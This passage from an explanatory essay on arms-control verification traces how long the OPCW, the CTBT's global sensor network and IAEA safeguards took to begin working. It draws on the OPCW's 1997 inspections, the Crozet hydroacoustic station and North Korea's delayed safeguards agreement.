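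The INF parties had exchanged their data before the treaty took effect, so OSIA knew which sites it would have to visit. The OPCW had to plan without knowing how many sites it would have to inspect. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called *schedules*. According to SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and ingredients with few peaceful uses, Schedule 2 covers key ingredients with more commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. The OPCW's first budget assumed 950 Schedule 2 plant sites and 1,500 Schedule 3 sites, but by December states had declared 265 and 394. Some members blamed the gap mainly on missing and incomplete declarations. Others thought some governments had underestimated how many of their plants processed or used these chemicals and so had to be declared.

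A 1988 paper at the Conference on Disarmament, where states negotiated the convention, anticipated this difficulty. It argued that states would need to exchange extensive data before the convention entered into force so that the right people and equipment could be assembled.

Poor estimates were one reason the OPCW underspent heavily. Its budget for the last eight months of 1997 was 88.8 million Dutch guilders, and it finished with a surplus of 36.1 million. Many governments paid their contributions late, so the organisation put off hiring staff and buying equipment. When the money arrived, the OPCW had too few personnel and procurement staff to spend it before the year ended.

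The OPCW's first inspection took place on 1–4 June at a plant in Tooele, Utah, that was destroying American chemical weapons, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). By the end of December the OPCW had made 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 countries. They covered all 34 declared former weapons factories, 26 weapons stores and 24 Schedule 1 facilities, but only four Schedule 2 plants.

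Inspectors spent more than three quarters of their working days in the United States, the only country then destroying its stockpile. They had to be present continuously at three destruction plants. The OPCW's health guideline was 120 days on site per inspector per year, so each position staffed year-round needed about three inspectors.

The OPCW's inspectors had no analytical equipment of their own on any inspection in 1997. When they took samples at weapons sites, they used the host's instruments, and sometimes the host's staff did the analysis while the inspectors watched. The OPCW's own instrument, a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, separates a sample into its components and identifies them by mass. It needed software that would let inspectors identify banned chemicals without revealing a company's other secrets. Technicians were still testing a modified version at the end of the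 year, and the reference database held less than a tenth of the relevant compounds.

The electronic document system also came into use late. It was in place when the convention entered into force, but outside auditors recommended better security, so staff had to handle confidential declarations on paper and photocopy them. Visas caused no trouble, but a few points of entry were too far from the declared sites for inspectors to arrive within the required 12 hours. The host also restricted the use of approved equipment during 37 inspections.

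Despite these limits, the first visits found errors in the declarations. Inspectors came across undeclared buildings and specialised equipment at former weapons factories, and parts of mobile filling stations at a weapons store. At some sites they couldn't confirm the declared quantity or identity of the chemicals. The OPCW's verification of declared weapons sites was working, but it was weaker than the number of inspections suggests.

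### Whether the four-year wait was useful

Some of the wait gave the OPCW useful time to prepare, since the member states could never have negotiated 70 decisions from nothing in three weeks. But training took much less time. The course lasted 20 weeks and its last trial inspections fell after 29 April 1997, so unless it had long breaks, it can't have started before about December 1996. By then Hungary had ratified and the date of entry into force was known. Given the same notice in July 1994, the commission could probably have trained the same number of people for January 1995.

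It is less certain that the rules would have been ready. An OPCW index of the commission's papers shows that experts were still working on contracts for trainees and the future organisation's financial rules in 1995 and 1996. If the treaty had entered into force in January 1995, they would not have finished in time, unless the earlier date had made them work faster. OSIA's staff settled many comparable questions in weeks because they thought inspections might begin on 1 May. But they answered to one government, while the commission had to satisfy dozens.

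More time didn't resolve some of the hardest questions. At the end of 1997, states still disagreed about the costs of verifying chemical weapons and about how to judge whether old munitions made between 1925 and 1946 were still usable. Other problems came to light only when people tried to use the system, so an earlier start would have exposed them sooner.

The most serious objection to an earlier start is that the United States and Russia might not have joined in time. The US Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force. Russia had still not joined in May, when its delegation blamed the country's economic difficulties, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *CWC Conference* (1997), and it joined only late in the year. These two countries had by far the largest stockpiles, so an OPCW that opened in 1995 without either of them would have had very few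 weapons to inspect. An approaching start date might or might not have pushed the Senate to vote sooner.

On this evidence, the OPCW could probably have begun inspections a year or two earlier, with about the same gaps in its equipment and declarations. But an earlier start would have had little value unless the United States had also ratified earlier.

### Industry plants and challenge inspections

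Inspections of the civilian chemical industry came later, and began much earlier in some countries than in others. The OPCW inspected its first Schedule 2 plants in November 1997 and no Schedule 3 plants that year. In the United States, Congress did not receive the bill to apply the convention in domestic law until May 1997, and industry inspections began only in May 2000, three years after the convention entered into force. Until then, inspectors visited factories in other member states but not in the United States, even though most of their work on weapons took place there.

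Challenge inspections are meant to catch what routine visits miss. Any member can request one at any site, declared or not, in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The first conference approved guidelines for them in May 1997, but by January 2003 the OPCW had made more than 1,050 routine inspections and no challenge inspections. The later mission to Syria took place under a separate arrangement.

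Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have not used challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. A state that requests one must also publicly accuse another state, and it may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating. But the OPCW's routine inspectors visit only declared sites, so years after the convention's verification began, inspecting a hidden weapons plant still depended on one government being willing to accuse another.

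## Building the test ban's global sensor network

A government can set off a nuclear explosion anywhere on its territory or at sea, so inspectors who visit only declared sites could not verify a ban on nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) relies instead on a worldwide network of sensors. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996. The network was about half finished when it detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, so verification took at most ten years from signature to start working. It is still not fully operational after more than thirty years, as about 91 per cent of the network meets its specifications and the treaty is not in force.

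### What the sensors detect

The preparatory commission for the treaty's future organisation is building the network. The commission is usually called the CTBTO. The treaty lists 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, which together form the International Monitoring System. In the table, the planned numbers come from the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. The last column comes from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and counts the stations that the commission has *certified* as meeting its technical standards.

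| Technology | What it detects | Stations planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same waves, to refine the location | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

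Sound travels so well through water that 11 stations can cover all the oceans. Six use underwater microphones, or *hydrophones*, which are sensitive but expensive to install. According to NTI, the other five use seismometers on islands, which detect the seismic waves that the sound produces when it reaches land.

Seismic and sound waves can show where and when something exploded and roughly how powerful it was, but proving that the explosion was nuclear requires detecting radioactive particles or gases. The gases matter most for underground tests, because they escape through rock more easily than particles do. Gas detection is also the least complete part of the network. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 26 of the 40 planned gas detectors.

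The stations send their readings over a closed network of satellite and land links to the International Data Centre in Vienna. A host country might want to alter the readings, so each station adds a digital signature to its data, and tamper detectors protect the equipment housings. Software and analysts then search the data for possible explosions. According to a CTBTO (2026) leaflet, every state that has signed the treaty receives the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected nuclear explosion within hours. Those states decide whether anyone has broken the ban.

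### Trials before the treaty

In 1976, two decades before the test ban treaty opened for signature, the disarmament conference in Geneva created a group of seismologists, the Group of Scientific Experts, to work out how states could collect and share seismic data. The group ran international trials in 1984 and 1991, and started a third, GSETT-3, in January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. Stations around the world sent seismic data to a prototype data centre near Washington, where analysts compiled bulletins of the events they found. Negotiators therefore had a working model when they wrote the monitoring system into the treaty.

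Some of the people who planned the trials went on to build the permanent network. Svein Mykkeltveit joined the group as a Norwegian delegate in 1986 and helped plan GSETT-3. From 1997 until 2019 he was a task leader in the CTBTO's working group on verification, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute where he worked. Some of the hardware was also older than the treaty. An early progress report on the Nippon Foundation's website lists three existing hydroacoustic stations, at Wake Island, Ascension Island and on Canada's west coast, that needed only upgrades.

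When the treaty opened for signature in 1996, the GSETT-3 network could already locate many seismic events, so the signatories had some monitoring from the start. But the trials had concentrated on seismology, so the CTBTO had less to build on for the other technologies.

### Seventeen years on the Crozet Islands

The table shows the usual steps in building a station. The right-hand column gives the dates for HA04, a hydroacoustic station off the Crozet Islands, a French territory in the southern Indian Ocean.

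| Step | What happens | HA04 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facility agreement | The host and the CTBTO settle their legal duties | Signed 13 July 2001, in force 1 May 2004 |
| Site survey | Engineers choose the exact position and design | Seabed and currents surveyed in February 2016 |
| Construction | A contractor installs the equipment | Ship left Cape Town on 13 December 2016 and finished by 29 December |
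| Data link | The station connects to Vienna | Undersea cables to the island, then a satellite link |
| Testing and certification | The CTBTO checks the equipment and data against its standards | Certified 19 June 2017 |

The table leaves out a failed first attempt at Crozet, where installation was already under way in the late 1990s, before France had signed its facility agreement. *Installing a Hydroacoustic Station at the Crozet Islands* reports that the station was damaged during a repair and then in a series of anchoring incidents, so the CTBTO had to remove the old equipment and start again. *Re-establishment of the IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04, Crozet Islands, France* (Haralabus, Stanley and colleagues, 2017) calls the whole project a "17 year saga".

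The location made every setback harder to recover from. The islands have no airstrip, so the team and its equipment had to come by ship. The nearest port is almost 3,000 kilometres away, and crews can work at sea only during a short summer season, according to *Installation of IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04 Crozet* (2017). A project that misses one summer may have to wait a year for the next.

The attempt that finally succeeded was fairly quick. The ship needed 16 days to reach the islands and install the hydrophones, and certification took another 172 days. The CTBTO got data sooner than that, because HA04 sent continuous readings to Vienna while engineers were still testing it. A count of certified stations therefore slightly understates how much of the network is useful at any moment.

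### What holds stations up

A station needs its host's consent, but it can often operate without a facility agreement. The CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* lists 42 host states with agreements in force in 2026, and the United States, China, Germany and Japan are not among them. Côte d'Ivoire signed its agreement in March 2026, for two stations in the existing network. Ecuador signed in 2015. Global Issues' *CTBTO to Install Two Nuclear Monitoring Stations in Ecuador* (2016) reports that the head of the CTBTO promised a year after the signing that two stations in the Galápagos would be among the quickest it had built. Ecuador's agreement is still not in force, but CTBTO technicians serviced an infrasound station there in 2025.

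The agreements make the work easier by exempting equipment from customs duties, giving CTBTO staff legal protection and committing the host to cooperate before the treaty enters into force. The customs exemption matters because the CTBTO sent 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025.

An unwilling host is much harder to work around. At the end of 2025, work had not started on 13 stations. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) credits political agreements and outreach for recent progress in states where there had been little or none. Pakistan is a listed host but has never signed the treaty. But cooperation can continue after a political break. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the last of its 32 facilities still received certification that December, according to Kommersant.

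Money has been less of a constraint than one might expect. Between 1997 and 2025 the CTBTO's budgets totalled about $3.1 billion at 2025 exchange rates. Installing and upgrading stations took $558 million of that, or less than $2 million for each station installed so far. Most of the rest went on operating the network, processing data, preparing inspections and administration. According to its annual report for 2005, the CTBTO spent 55 per cent of its capital fund in 2004 and 82 per cent in 2005. This suggests that in those years, like the chemical weapons inspectorate in 1997, it had more money than it could spend.

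Funding is becoming a bigger problem as the equipment ages. In 2025 more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support, and late that year the member states froze the budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms. Host states must themselves pay to maintain the 120 auxiliary seismic stations.

Damage has set back stations that were already complete. A tsunami destroyed the hydroacoustic station at Chile's Juan Fernández islands in 2010, and the CTBTO had to reinstall its underwater system. In March 2014 a cable near Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, broke and cut off data from half of a station that the CTBTO had certified in 2000. The CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes how a cable ship recovered both ends of the broken cable from a seabed more than 1.5 kilometres down and spliced in a new section. Data from that half started to reach Vienna again on 17 June 2026, 12 years after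 the break.

The Diego Garcia break shows why certification is an imperfect measure. When the CTBTO certified HA04, it announced that the hydroacoustic network was complete (CTBTO 2017), but half of the Diego Garcia station had sent no data for three years. The 11 hydroacoustic stations were not all fully operational until June 2026, and no other part of the global network has reached that point. Smaller interruptions are common. In 2024 the certified primary seismic stations supplied about 88 per cent of the data they should have, and the hydroacoustic stations about 85 per cent.

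### The count since 1996

The CTBTO's first nine staff started work in Vienna in March 1997. A later head of the organisation recalled in its anniversary book that he drafted the first budget with his computer on cardboard boxes. The staff had to write technical standards as well as build stations, and they were still revising the certification procedures in May 1999.

| Date | Years since signature | Certified stations | Certified laboratories | Total out of 337 |
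| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1996 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2004 | 8 | 119 | 5 | 124 |
| End of 2005 | 9 | 156 | 6 | 162 |
| End of 2019 | 23 | Not stated | Not stated | 300 |
| June 2025 | 29 | 292 | 14 | 306 |
| End of 2025 | 29 | 293 | 14 | 307 |

The figures for 2004 are the total for 2005 minus that year's additions. The total for 2019 is from *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. By June 2025 the CTBTO had installed 301 stations, nine more than it had certified. *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (Scoop, 2025), a press release from that November, gives 307 certified facilities. The CTBTO's July 2026 leaflet gives only a rounded figure, over 90 per cent.

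Progress was fastest in the middle of the period. The CTBTO certified 38 facilities in 2005, then an average of about ten a year until 2019. It added only seven in the next six years. At that rate the last 30 would take until about 2051, but this is a weak forecast because decisions by a few governments could speed up the work or stop it. The remaining stations are also a poor guide to how long a typical one takes to build, because many of them are left only because their hosts or locations were the most difficult.

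### Detecting North Korea's tests

North Korea held its first nuclear test in October 2006, when the CTBTO had certified about half of its planned facilities. Twenty-two of the network's seismic stations detected the explosion, and the data centre in Vienna narrowed its location to an area of 880 square kilometres, less than the 1,000 square kilometres that the treaty allows an inspection team to search. When North Korea tested its sixth device in September 2017, 189 stations detected the explosion, and analysts narrowed the area to 109 square kilometres.

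Part of the improvement came from the larger explosion in 2017, which had a seismic magnitude of 6.07, compared with 4.08 in 2006. Each step on that scale means ten times as much ground motion, so the 2017 test shook the ground about a hundred times as much and was easier for distant stations to detect. Comparing the two tests is therefore a weak measure of how much the network had improved. The 2006 result by itself is better evidence of what a partial network can do, because it was the first test and had a small signal.

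North Korea's tests were also easier cases than a treaty violation would be, because North Korea announced them and had never signed the treaty. Several governments would probably have detected them with their own seismometers. The network's main contribution was to give all signatories, including those with no seismic stations of their own, the same data in near real time. In 2005, according to the CTBTO's magazine, more than 700 people in 89 countries were using the system provisionally. By 2025, about 2,000 people in 153 countries had access.

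The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant in November 2026 that the designers had wanted the network to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The network can now detect explosions of 500 tonnes anywhere in the world. Floyd notes in *Less testing was a choice* that this is about three per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. He expects the threshold to keep falling as sensors and analysis improve, and says artificial intelligence already helps analysts find weak signals in background noise.

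Even if the CTBTO finishes all 337 facilities, the sensors will verify only part of the ban, because the treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. Floyd accepts that the network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero, because it wasn't designed to. For explosions below 500 tonnes, verification has to rely on other methods, including consultations between governments and, as a last resort, on-site inspection.

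This gap matters in a current dispute. In late 2025 Donald Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests and said he had ordered American testing "on an equal basis", according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Russia and China deny the accusation. If the alleged explosions were small enough, the sensors could not show whether they happened, and the treaty's inspectors can't visit the sites to check.

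### Forty-four states must ratify

Inspectors will have no right of access until the treaty enters into force, 180 days after the last of 44 named states has ratified it. The 44 are the states that took part in the disarmament conference's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to International Atomic Energy Agency lists. Any one of them can therefore block the treaty indefinitely by not ratifying it.

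Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the number missing has grown from eight to nine since 2017. Ratifications by states outside the 44 don't bring the treaty any closer to entering into force. Tonga's, in July 2026, brought the total to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

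The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states to enter into force. Under that rule, the test ban would have entered into force long ago, and inspectors could have gone to any state that had joined. But it would have covered only three of the nine nuclear-armed states: Britain, France and Russia. The negotiators chose a rule that protects each nuclear power from being bound while its rivals are free to test, and as a result the treaty still binds no state. Floyd has suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify together, which would address the fear among these three largest nuclear powers of being bound before their rivals. India, Pakistan, North Korea and the others would still have to ratify.

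The negotiators foresaw some delay, so the treaty provides for conferences on how to speed up ratification if it has not entered into force within three years of opening for signature. States held the fourteenth conference in September 2025.

The sensors can operate before the treaty enters into force because each host country can choose to accept a station, and the signatories have paid for the network since 1997. The treaty also requires the verification system to be ready by then, which gives the CTBTO a reason to keep building. But an inspection might have to go ahead against the accused state's wishes, so the right to demand one has to be legally binding.

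### Practising inspections that nobody can request

Once the treaty is in force, a member that suspects a test could ask for an inspection. The treaty organisation's Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to agree. A team would then search the area for physical evidence, such as radioactive traces or aftershocks.

The CTBTO has held large rehearsals of on-site inspections in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. NBC Namibia gave the dates of the latest exercise as 10 October to 20 November. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, and the CTBTO planned to ship around 150 tonnes of equipment to the site. The organisers wrote a scenario and planted evidence, but used no nuclear material. Separate groups played the inspectors, the inspected state and the governments that had requested the inspection. Summers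 and Bramnik wrote in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* that the exercise was to cover an area close to the treaty's limit of 1,000 square kilometres.

Oleg Rozhkov, who runs the CTBTO's inspection division, said the 2026 exercise in Namibia was only the third of its kind in the organisation's thirty years (Africanews, *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Even an exercise needs a country willing to host it. Sri Lanka was due to host this one in 2025, but announced in February of that year that it no longer could. The CTBTO had to negotiate with Namibia instead, and the exercise took place a year late.

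The CTBTO began developing inspector training in early 1997 and now has about 240 trained people on its list. That is more than twice as many as the chemical weapons inspectorate started with, so a shortage of people is unlikely to cause much delay if the CTBT ever enters into force. Its inspection methods are less complete. In 2025 the CTBTO was still working on drilling and on ways to measure argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground nuclear explosion produces in the surrounding rock, and its operating manual for inspections was still a draft.

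## Negotiating IAEA safeguards one state at a time

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), each member without nuclear weapons needs its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. A government that refuses to sign one keeps inspectors out of only its own country, whereas under the test ban one government can block inspections everywhere. Finland's agreement took effect less than two years after the treaty did, while Somalia's took 56 years. North Korea's took more than six years after it joined, and in that time the country ran a new reactor and began extracting plutonium.

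### From the IAEA's Statute to a model agreement

The United Nations started debating nuclear inspections in 1946. According to Mayhew and colleagues, its Atomic Energy Commission argued about where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power and the commission stopped working. The IAEA's 1957 Statute created a permanent body with the authority to inspect, but it didn't place any country under inspection. The agency could apply safeguards only to projects it had assisted or at the request of governments.

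The IAEA adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961 and made its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway. It issued a broader set of rules in 1965. Agreements under these rules covered particular items, such as one reactor and its fuel, and gave inspectors no rights over anything else in the country. North Korea accepted such an agreement in 1977 for a Soviet-supplied research reactor and a small experimental assembly. It could still build other reactors without telling the agency.

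The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It extended safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful use in every member state without nuclear weapons, but left the details to later agreements. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member governments that oversees the agency, set up a committee to write a model agreement. The Board approved the model in the spring of 1971. An agreement based on it is called a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* and provides for inspections, sampling, seals and cameras. Most governments have had little left to negotiate.

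| Step | What happens | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiation | The state and the IAEA adapt the model text | Talks start within 180 days of the NPT's entry into force, or by the day a later member joins |
| Board approval | The Board of Governors authorises the agreement | None |
| Entry into force | The state signs and completes its own legal procedures | 18 months after talks start |
| Initial report | The state lists all the nuclear material the agreement covers | 30 days after the end of the month of entry into force |
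| Design information | The state describes each existing plant and how material moves through it | During talks on the subsidiary arrangements |
| Subsidiary arrangements | The two sides settle detailed procedures, plant by plant | A target of 90 days after entry into force |
| First inspection | Inspectors begin checking the initial report | No fixed date |

The steps before a safeguards agreement enters into force depend almost entirely on the state's willingness to take them. Once the agreement is in force, the IAEA has its own legal rights and can start inspecting before the subsidiary arrangements are ready. These early visits, which the IAEA calls *ad hoc inspections*, serve as baseline inspections.

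### Who met the deadline

For the treaty's original members, talks had to start by 1 September 1970 and agreements had to be in force by 1 March 1972. The committee was still writing the model agreement when the first deadline passed, and once it finished, governments had less than a year to use the model before the second.

| State | Joined the NPT | Latest date allowed | Agreement in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
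| Finland | 1969 | 1 March 1972 | 9 February 1972 |
| Five Euratom states | 2 May 1975 | 2 November 1976 | 21 February 1977 |
| Japan | 8 June 1976 | 8 December 1977 | 2 December 1977 |
| North Korea | 12 December 1985 | 12 June 1987 | 10 April 1992 |
| South Africa | 10 July 1991 | 10 January 1993 | 16 September 1991 |
| Somalia | 1970 | 1 March 1972 | 2026 |
| Guinea | 1985 | October 1986 | 2026 |
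| Equatorial Guinea | 1984 | May 1986 | Not yet, as of June 2026 |

Finland had the first safeguards agreement under the NPT, three weeks before its deadline. Japan also met its deadline. The five states of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, missed theirs by less than four months. The five were Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany.

These results look better than they were, because the deadline applies only once a state has joined the treaty. West Germany signed in November 1969 and Japan in February 1970, but both settled the main safeguards questions before they ratified. Each took more than seven years from signature to bring an agreement into force. Euratom already had its own inspectors and didn't want the IAEA to duplicate their work, and Japan wanted terms as favourable as Euratom's. West Germany and Japan also had large nuclear industries to protect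 from intrusive inspection.

South Africa finished the legal steps in only 68 days. It had secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and its government wanted international acceptance. The model text was twenty years old by then, so a willing government could move that quickly.

The longest delays have mostly been in countries with little or nothing to inspect. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists only four states with no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. South Sudan has not joined the NPT. In June 2026 the EU (2026) congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing theirs into force that year, as did the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, in *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). That appears to leave Equatorial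 Guinea as the only NPT member that has never had one. The IAEA says its board has approved the text, so the remaining steps are up to the country's government.

None of these countries has a significant nuclear industry, and their governments have had little reason to hurry the paperwork. The number of states without agreements is therefore a poor measure of the danger. In the late 1980s many more states lacked agreements, and North Korea mattered most among them.

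### What North Korea did before inspectors arrived

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union required this before it would supply power reactors, which were never delivered. North Korea's safeguards agreement was "nearly five years overdue" when it took effect, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), an extract from Fischer's history of the agency.

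Other governments complained, including at the treaty's 1990 review conference, but North Korea tried to set political conditions, including that the United States remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of American short-range nuclear weapons from bases abroad, and North Korea signed its safeguards agreement the following January. The agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, 2,311 days after North Korea had joined the treaty. The NPT sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and until the agreement took effect the IAEA had the right to visit only the two facilities covered in 1977.

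North Korea expanded its nuclear program during this time. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that a 5-megawatt reactor, which the country had built itself, began operating at Yongbyon in 1986. North Korea then began work on the first of two larger reactors. Around 1987 it started building a *reprocessing plant*, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and called it a Radiochemical Laboratory. It later said that it had separated some plutonium there in 1990.

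All three reactors were similar to those that had produced plutonium for Britain's first warheads. Fischer writes that the 50-megawatt reactor, due for completion in 1995, could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. If output scales with size, the small reactor could have made four or five kilograms a year at full power, enough for one warhead every year or two. The plutonium would have stayed inside the used fuel until North Korea reprocessed it.

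The NPT would have allowed all these plants if they had been under safeguards. If North Korea's safeguards agreement had entered into force in June 1987, the reactor would have been running for about a year and the reprocessing plant would barely have existed. Inspectors could have followed the fuel from then on and measured the plutonium as the plant produced it. North Korea might still have obstructed them, as it did later, but other governments would have seen the obstruction several years earlier.

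### Discrepancies within three months

Verification moved quickly once the agreement was in force. North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992, almost four weeks before it was due. Inspections began that month, and by July inspectors had found evidence that North Korea's report was wrong, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Verification therefore started working about three months after the agreement entered into force, but more than six and a half years after North Korea joined the treaty.

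North Korea showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had extracted in a single operation from damaged fuel rods. The IAEA could test that claim because the make-up of plutonium depends partly on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Separated plutonium also builds up americium, another radioactive element, at a known rate, so inspectors can use a sample to work out when the separation took place. If North Korea's account was true, the plutonium and the leftover waste should have matched each other and the reactor's declared history, but they matched neither. Fischer says the analyses showed several separation operations, so North Korea must have made more plutonium than it had declared. It remained unclear whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

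The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that looked like stores for nuclear waste. North Korea had left both out of its initial report, and had planted trees and used other camouflage to hide their purpose. Waste from those sites could have helped show how much plutonium the country had separated. In September 1992 IAEA officials briefly visited one of them, but saw only what seemed to be a one-storey building under military control. They later learned that it also had a floor below ground.

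North Korea refused to let the inspectors return. It argued that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from another country. The IAEA replied that a site's military status did not exempt it from inspection. On 9 February 1993, after months of talks, the agency formally requested a *special inspection*, which gives inspectors access beyond the usual places when a state's information is inadequate. Its board backed the request on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

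The IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993, 356 days after its safeguards agreement entered into force, and referred the case to the UN Security Council. In May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to invite North Korea to comply. The special inspection never took place. The IAEA had shown that it could detect a false declaration, but it depended on other governments to act on one.

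### Evidence that disappeared

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT on 11 June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. For the next year it let inspectors do only limited work, such as maintaining surveillance equipment.

The small reactor's fuel was now the best remaining record of what had happened before 1992. If it was still the original load, as North Korea claimed, the country could have extracted only a limited amount of plutonium. If North Korea had already replaced it, a whole load of used fuel might be missing. The IAEA proposed removing the rods in a way that would preserve the evidence. But in May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the reactor using a method that made it almost impossible to reconstruct the fuel's history.

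The difficulty of reconstructing a reactor's history was perhaps the most lasting effect of the late start. Inspectors can record what goes in and what comes out if they arrive before the reactor starts, but if they arrive six years later, they have to work backwards from material and records that the state controls and can destroy.

The United States and North Korea ended the immediate crisis with the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its plants in return for two power reactors and other benefits. The IAEA's board authorised monitoring of the freeze three weeks later, and the agency kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously until 2002. The inspectors could tell whether the frozen plants were operating, but couldn't find out how much plutonium North Korea already had. The deal didn't require North Korea to disclose this until much of the reactor project was complete,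 which Fischer estimated would take at least five to seven years.

In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need another three to four years to verify North Korea's initial report. North Korea never agreed to discuss the programme of work. It began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December 2002 and ordered the inspectors out five days later, while its 1992 baseline was still incomplete.

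### Why declared sites were not enough

Safeguards under the 1971 model work much like a financial audit. Inspectors take the amount of nuclear material a plant held at the last check, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure. For example, a hypothetical plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30 should hold 90. If inspectors measure only 82, they need an explanation for the missing eight kilograms, which the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

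This method can detect theft or diversion from a declared plant, but not a secret plant with its own supply of uranium, because none of that material is in the accounts. The model agreement covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, but confined routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. To go beyond those points, the IAEA needed a special inspection, which required some reason for suspicion and usually meant a confrontation with the state. Countries with large civil nuclear industries had wanted these limits, partly to protect commercial secrets.

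In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared facilities. The inspections had worked as designed, but they assumed that a cheating state would divert material from a declared plant. North Korea's false report was easier to detect because North Korea let inspectors sample plutonium from the operations it was trying to hide.

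### Six years to write the Additional Protocol

The IAEA could fix some weaknesses in safeguards under its existing powers. The board reaffirmed its right to make special inspections at undeclared sites, and the agency began to use satellite images from governments. In 1993 it started a wider review, called Programme 93+2 because it was meant to take two years. The measures that needed new legal authority took longer. The board didn't approve the Model Additional Protocol, which covered them, until May 1997, about six years after Iraq's programme came to light.

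A state that accepts the protocol has to report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of certain equipment. Its first declaration is due within 180 days. Inspectors can go to any part of a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take swabs and other environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared activities. They no longer need to accuse a government of anything before they look beyond the agreed points, although they can't search the whole country at will.

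Each state again had to accept the new rules separately, and this time the NPT set no deadline. Australia was the first to do so, in December 1997. By May 2023, 135 of the NPT's non-nuclear members had ratified a protocol, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). By the end of 2025, 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counted 47 states that had the agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024, including Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, which all have nuclear power plants in operation or under construction.

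A state can apply the protocol before ratifying it, but stopping may then be easier. Iran signed its protocol in December 2003 and has twice applied it without ratifying it, most recently until February 2021 (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

Even a minor correction can take decades when each state has to agree to it. Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a *small quantities protocol*, which suspends most inspection and reporting requirements. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that the original version was too weak. A state can adopt the revised text by exchanging letters with the IAEA, but 11 still had the old one at the end of 2025, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The IAEA no longer draws safeguards conclusions about those states.

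### How long it takes to rule out secret material

The IAEA can eventually conclude that all nuclear material in a state with both instruments remains in peaceful use. It calls this the *broader conclusion* because it covers undeclared as well as declared material. Analysts compare the state's reports with inspection results, environmental samples, satellite images and trade data, and follow up on any discrepancies. They can't prove that nothing is hidden, so the conclusion means that they have looked widely enough and found no sign of hidden material.

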